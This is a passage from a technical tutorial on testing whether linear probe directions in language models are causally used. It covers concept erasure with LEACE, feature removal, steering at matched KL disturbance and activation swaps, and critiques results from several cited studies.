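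To measure disturbance, the evaluator runs the model on unrelated text. If p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities for the next token without and with the edit, the disturbance at one position is

K = Σ p₀ ln(p₀ / p₁), with the sum over all possible next tokens.

The evaluator averages K over many neutral sentences. This average is zero if the edit changes nothing, and a value of 0.002 corresponds to moving a 50–50 prediction between two words to about 53–47.

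The evaluator also has to choose the behaviour before running the test, because checking 20 unrelated behaviours, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, gives a 64% chance of at least one. The behaviour should be one that the concept could plausibly influence, such as refusals for toxicity.

The evaluator has to run this test, like a test of a probe's accuracy, on texts that were not used to find the direction or to choose the layer or strength.

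### Erasing a direction

The simplest erasure gives every text the same value along w:

x′ = x − (w · (x − m)) w,

where m is the average activation. The evaluator usually applies this at every token, because later layers could otherwise recover the concept from tokens left unedited. The model then completes its computation from the edited activations, and the evaluator measures the chosen behaviour.

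Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) developed this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT and properties such as parts of speech. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed its direction from BERT's activations, and repeated both steps until linear classifiers could no longer detect the property. They then compared how much this worsened BERT's predictions of missing words with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

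Repeated removal was necessary because one probe's direction rarely contains everything a new probe could use. The same is true in the two-number example from the previous section if harmless texts average (0, 0) and toxic texts average (1, 0). Erasing the best probe's direction, (1, −0.9), leaves the class averages 0.67 apart, and a new probe trained on what remains has an AUROC of 0.63.

Erasing the mean-difference direction d makes the class averages equal, so a logistic regression can't do better than a constant guess. But in the example, erasing d sets the first number to 0.5 for every text, which also deletes any other information in that number, such as information about slang.

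LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), makes the class averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change. For a concept with two classes, the formula is

x′ = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d,

where Σ is the covariance of the activations over both classes. The term in brackets is a rescaled score from the covariance-adjusted probe, and the edit subtracts that score along the mean difference. In the language of the previous section, LEACE measures the concept with the filter and removes it along the pattern.

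In the example, the intervention replaces each message's first number with 0.5 plus 0.9 times the second, the value predicted from slang alone. The friendly message at (1.2, 1.3) moves to (1.67, 1.3), and the formal insult at (0.3, −0.8) moves to (−0.22, −0.8).

| Edit in the two-number example | Distance between class averages | AUROC of a new linear probe | Average squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
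| None | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Erase the probe's direction | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Erase the mean-difference direction | 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| LEACE | 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

LEACE removes only the information that linear classifiers can use. In the earlier example where a lie depended on the product of two numbers, the class averages were already equal, so LEACE would change nothing and the next layer could still compute the product. Later layers may also rebuild a concept from information that LEACE left in place. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE at every layer in turn.

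Erasure can also remove more than the concept. If most of the toxic texts are about politics, the mean difference includes politics, and a drop in refusals may come from removing the topic rather than toxicity. A change in behaviour therefore shows only that the behaviour depended on something the edit removed, which may not be the concept. If nothing changes, the evaluator can conclude only that the behaviour didn't need the linear information removed at that layer.

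*Causal Tongue-Tie*, the study of questions about cause and effect, includes an erasure test with several of these controls. It paired 30 questions with versions that swap cause and effect, and measured how much Qwen2.5-7B's next-token probabilities differed between the two. Then, at layer 27 of the model's 28 layers, it erased the direction along which the activations of such pairs differ most.

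| What the edit erased | Change in the gap between paired predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Main direction of difference for commonsense questions | −96.3% |
| The same kind of direction for questions with nonsense words | −31.7% |
| Information about the label, with LEACE | −21.6% |
| Random direction | +0.7% |

The model clearly depends on this direction to treat the two versions differently, since removing a random direction had almost no effect. However, the test is nearly circular. The researchers chose the direction because paired activations differ along it, so removing that difference near the output leaves the model little else to tell the versions apart. The result would be stronger if the researchers had chosen the direction without using the 30 pairs.

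LEACE's weak effect also suggests that much of the gap comes from something other than the label, perhaps the wording. *Causal Tongue-Tie* acknowledges that its original label for causal direction partly coincides with the question's format.

### Removing the features behind a probe's score

An evaluator can also examine the earlier computations that put the concept into the activations. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of a model produce a probe's score and tested whether the model's choice of next token depends on them. They used mean-difference probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

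The researchers used transcoders to get parts small enough to interpret. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders, but they use a few active features to reproduce the output of a layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For each prompt, the researchers listed the features that contributed most to the probe's score and those that contributed most to the model's preferred next token. They then removed the features that appeared on only one list, or on both, and ran the model again. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, with 50 prompts per concept.

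| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only on the probe's list | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only on the token's list | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| On both lists | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features the probe relies on cut its score by 60% but changed none of the model's next tokens. Removing the features the model relies on to predict the next token changed every token but left the probe's score almost unchanged. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce its output.

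That conclusion looks too strong given the last row of the table. For toxicity, about 166 features were on both lists and about 190 were on the probe's list alone, so almost half of the features behind the score also contributed to the output. Removing the shared features lowered the score slightly more and changed 38% of the tokens. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for nearly the whole score, and removing them changed two thirds of the tokens. Palit and colleagues attribute the weaker separation for truthfulness to this overlap.

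The outcome measure could also miss an effect, because it records only whether the most likely next token changed. If an edit lowered that token's probability from 90% to 40% and raised the second most likely token's to 30%, the measure would record no change. Measuring the shift in the whole distribution, as K does, would detect this.

A single next token may also be the wrong behaviour to test. In one of the paper's examples, a neutral report quotes a toxic message and the model continues with "removed". Many continuations would fit equally well after a harmless quotation, so this token is weak evidence about whether the model uses information about toxicity. The model might use that information several words later, or when deciding whether to answer a request.

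Some of the dissociation follows from how the researchers chose the features. They selected one set for its contribution to the score and the other for its contribution to the token, so each set was likely to affect its own target. The small effects on the other target are the informative results. The sets also differed in size, with about 347 features on the token's list alone, and the paper doesn't report a control that removes the same number of random features.

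The toxicity result replicated on Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the probe's own features lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10 and again changed no tokens. Truthfulness was not a useful replication test on that model because the probe was only 55.2% accurate at the layer tested, only about 11 features were on its list alone, and removing them had almost no effect on the score.

### Steering and probing at equal disturbance

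Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αw.

If y is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-odds of a refusal, then for a small α

change in y ≈ α (g · w),

where g is the gradient of y, which gives how quickly y changes with each number in the activation. The effect depends on the overlap between w and g. It doesn't depend on whether activations ever move along w when the model processes ordinary text, so successful steering shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it.

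Increasing α increases the effect until the model's text becomes incoherent. Comparing two directions at the same α is therefore unfair if one disturbs the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal K. For each of 14 directions, from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference, they steered at six strengths, measured K on 200 neutral sentences, and interpolated the effect at a common value of K. The common values ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028, similar to K in the 53–47 example.

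For truthfulness, the outcome was the log-likelihood of a true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the prompt was part of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the outcome was the log-odds of words such as "great" over words such as "awful".

The best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best ones for probing. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison for both concepts at ten layers in each of three models, giving 60 combinations. In each combination, they identified the directions statistically tied for best at probing and those tied for best at steering. The steering set was closer to the mean difference in 59 combinations, although the two sets partly overlapped in four of these.

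The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference barely affected truthfulness. A few of the other 59 combinations are weak evidence for a similar reason. In an early Gemma layer, for example, all the truthfulness effects were so close to zero that almost every direction tied for best. The 60 combinations are also far from independent, because they come from only three models and two datasets. Even so, the pattern held wherever steering had a clear effect, and it still held when probing and steering used matching texts.

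The geometry accounts for much of the gap. If the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, the relative effect of a direction w is approximately

(strength allowed for w / strength allowed for d) × cos(w, d).

At the probe end, the cosine with the mean difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit on K allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along the mean difference. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong, the predicted effect is 0.3 × 1.4 = 42% of the mean difference's. For truthfulness, with λ equal to the average variance (near the best probe), the formula predicted 38% on Llama, but the measured effect was 21%. On Gemma it predicted 33%, but the measured effect was 64%, so other parts of the push also matter there.

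It is much less certain whether some direction between the two ends steers better than the mean difference. The next table shows the best direction's effect relative to that of the mean difference, where 1 means the two are equally strong. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept and model | Original texts | Matching texts for probing and steering | Rotation instead of addition |
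| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.73 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 1.07 | 1.87 | 1.17 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 1.31 | 1.03 | No comparison possible |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 1.56 | 1.31 | No comparison possible |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.62 |

With matching texts, the sentiment gain in the first column disappears on two models and shrinks on the third. The 1.87 for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt.

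The last column comes from an edit that turns the activation towards w while keeping its length. The size of this edit depends on the text. On Llama and Qwen, it acted more strongly on the task than on neutral sentences for intermediate directions, so those directions could get a larger push on the task even when K was equal on neutral text. In general, matching disturbance on unrelated text doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the text where the evaluator measures the behaviour.

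*AxBench* accounts for steering's side effects on the task. A language model rates each steered reply on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that keeps mentioning the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. A trained probe and the mean difference were about equally good at detecting concepts, but the mean difference was better at steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that edited activations. Evaluations of steering as a practical tool should therefore include prompting as a baseline.

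### Detecting errors without correcting them

Whether steering appears to work can depend on the behaviour chosen. Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions that allowed the answer "I don't know". The direction was the mean difference between questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. They classified a wrong answer with no correct alternative as uncertain if at most two of five further samples repeated it, and as confident if at least four did.

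| Increase in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction at equal K | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, "unknown" direction | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The direction raised abstention on uncertain errors far more than a random one did. The random direction also had an effect on Llama and Qwen, so without this control the evaluator would credit the concept with changes that adding any direction could cause. A simple explanation for the result is that the direction largely separates declining from answering correctly, since the model had declined to answer between 68% and 92% of the questions without a correct answer.

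Steering rarely corrected wrong answers. Among errors where another sample had been correct, it corrected 11% on Llama and 3% on the other two models, while random directions corrected 6% to 9%. If the researchers had measured only corrections, they would have concluded that the direction had no causal role.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether steering corrects a model's wrong answers. They trained probes to predict whether seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, would answer trivia questions wrongly. The best AUROC for each model was between 0.58 and 0.73. They then steered each model by adding the mean difference to the activation just before the answer, in both directions and at three strengths. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and setting.

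This shows that a direction that can detect a problem may not fix it, but it is weak evidence that the models don't use the direction. Adding a vector for truthfulness can't make a model name a book's author if the model never learned who wrote the book. The direction could still affect how confidently the model answers or whether it abstains, but the experiment measured neither.

An exact zero is also surprising. Roy and colleagues report that it persisted when they sampled answers at random, although sampling alone usually turns a few wrong answers into right ones. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, sampling without steering corrected Llama's answers to 71 questions. The intervention or the scoring in Roy and colleagues' experiment may not have worked as intended. They don't report results for a random direction or how often steering changed the answer at all, either of which would have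 helped to check this. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a direction without a causal role from a badly set intervention.

### Swapping between matched inputs

Steering requires the evaluator to pick a strength, which may push activations to values that never occur. A swap takes the value from another input instead. For inputs A and B, such as a polite request and an abusive version of it, the evaluator stores B's activation, runs the model on A and replaces A's activation with

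x′ = x_A + (w · x_B − w · x_A) w.

Only the component along w changes. The share of the difference in behaviour that this recovers is

(y′ − y_A) / (y_B − y_A).

If the log-odds of a refusal are −2 for A and 2 for B, and the swap raises A's to 1, the swap recovers 75% of the difference. Swapping between two inputs with the same label should change the log-odds little, so it is a useful control.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that even a complete recovery can be misleading. In this invented example, an activation has two numbers. The first is 0 for A and 2 for B, but later layers ignore it. Later layers add the second to the refusal score, but it is 0 for both inputs. The real difference in refusals comes through another part of the model, which adds 0 to the score for A and 1 for B. The evaluator tests the direction w = (1, 1)/√2.

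| Run | Activation | From the other part | Refusal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A with B's component along w | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| A with B's whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The swap along w makes A's refusal score equal to B's even though w doesn't carry the difference. The swap uses the difference in the first number to switch on the second, which plays no role in either normal run. Swapping the whole activation has no effect, and neither does swapping each number separately.

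This illusion is most likely when an evaluator searches for the direction with the largest swap effect, because such combinations can produce large effects. A mean-difference direction computed from the same kind of inputs can't include the second number, because its average is the same for both classes, but a probe can, because it may give weight to numbers that only help cancel noise.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that it can also include explanations most people would accept, and they attributed the cases found in real models to how the earlier study trained and evaluated its directions. The disagreement is partly about what should count as a mechanism. Under either view, researchers still need practical checks, such as also swapping the whole activation and testing on pairs that were not used to find w.

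In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, the two kinds of swap showed the opposite pattern to the illusion. Shifting only the component along the causal direction to more commonsense-like values changed the accuracy of the model's yes/no answers by at most 0.025. The paper describes this as a failure to detect an effect at that sample size and strength, not as proof of no effect. Replacing the whole activation at the last token with one from a matched question corrected 57% of the model's 42 wrong answers.

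The erasure test showed that the direction mattered for the difference between paired predictions, but changing the direction alone didn't control the answer. The full swap's effect is partly to be expected. At layer 27 of 28, the swap replaces nearly everything the model uses to choose its next token, so the model tends to give the other question's answer. With only two possible answers, even donors with "Yes" or "No" assigned at random would correct about half of the errors.

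### The strongest claim each result supports

The table assumes that the evaluator chose the behaviour in advance and tested on texts that had no part in finding the direction.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Erasure changes the behaviour much more than erasing random directions does, with little effect on unrelated text | On these inputs, the behaviour depends on something the edit removed |
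| Erasure has no effect on the behaviour | The behaviour doesn't need that linear information at that layer and those tokens |
| Steering changes the behaviour more than a random direction at equal K | The direction can influence the behaviour |
| Steering fails at every strength tested | This edit doesn't control the behaviour in these settings |
| Swapping the component moves A's behaviour towards B's, and so does swapping the whole activation | The component probably carries part of the difference between these inputs |
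| Swapping the component works, but swapping the whole activation doesn't | The direction can influence the behaviour, but may play no part in it normally |
| Removing features lowers the probe's score but leaves the next token unchanged | Those features contribute to the score, and the model's top choice on these prompts doesn't need them |
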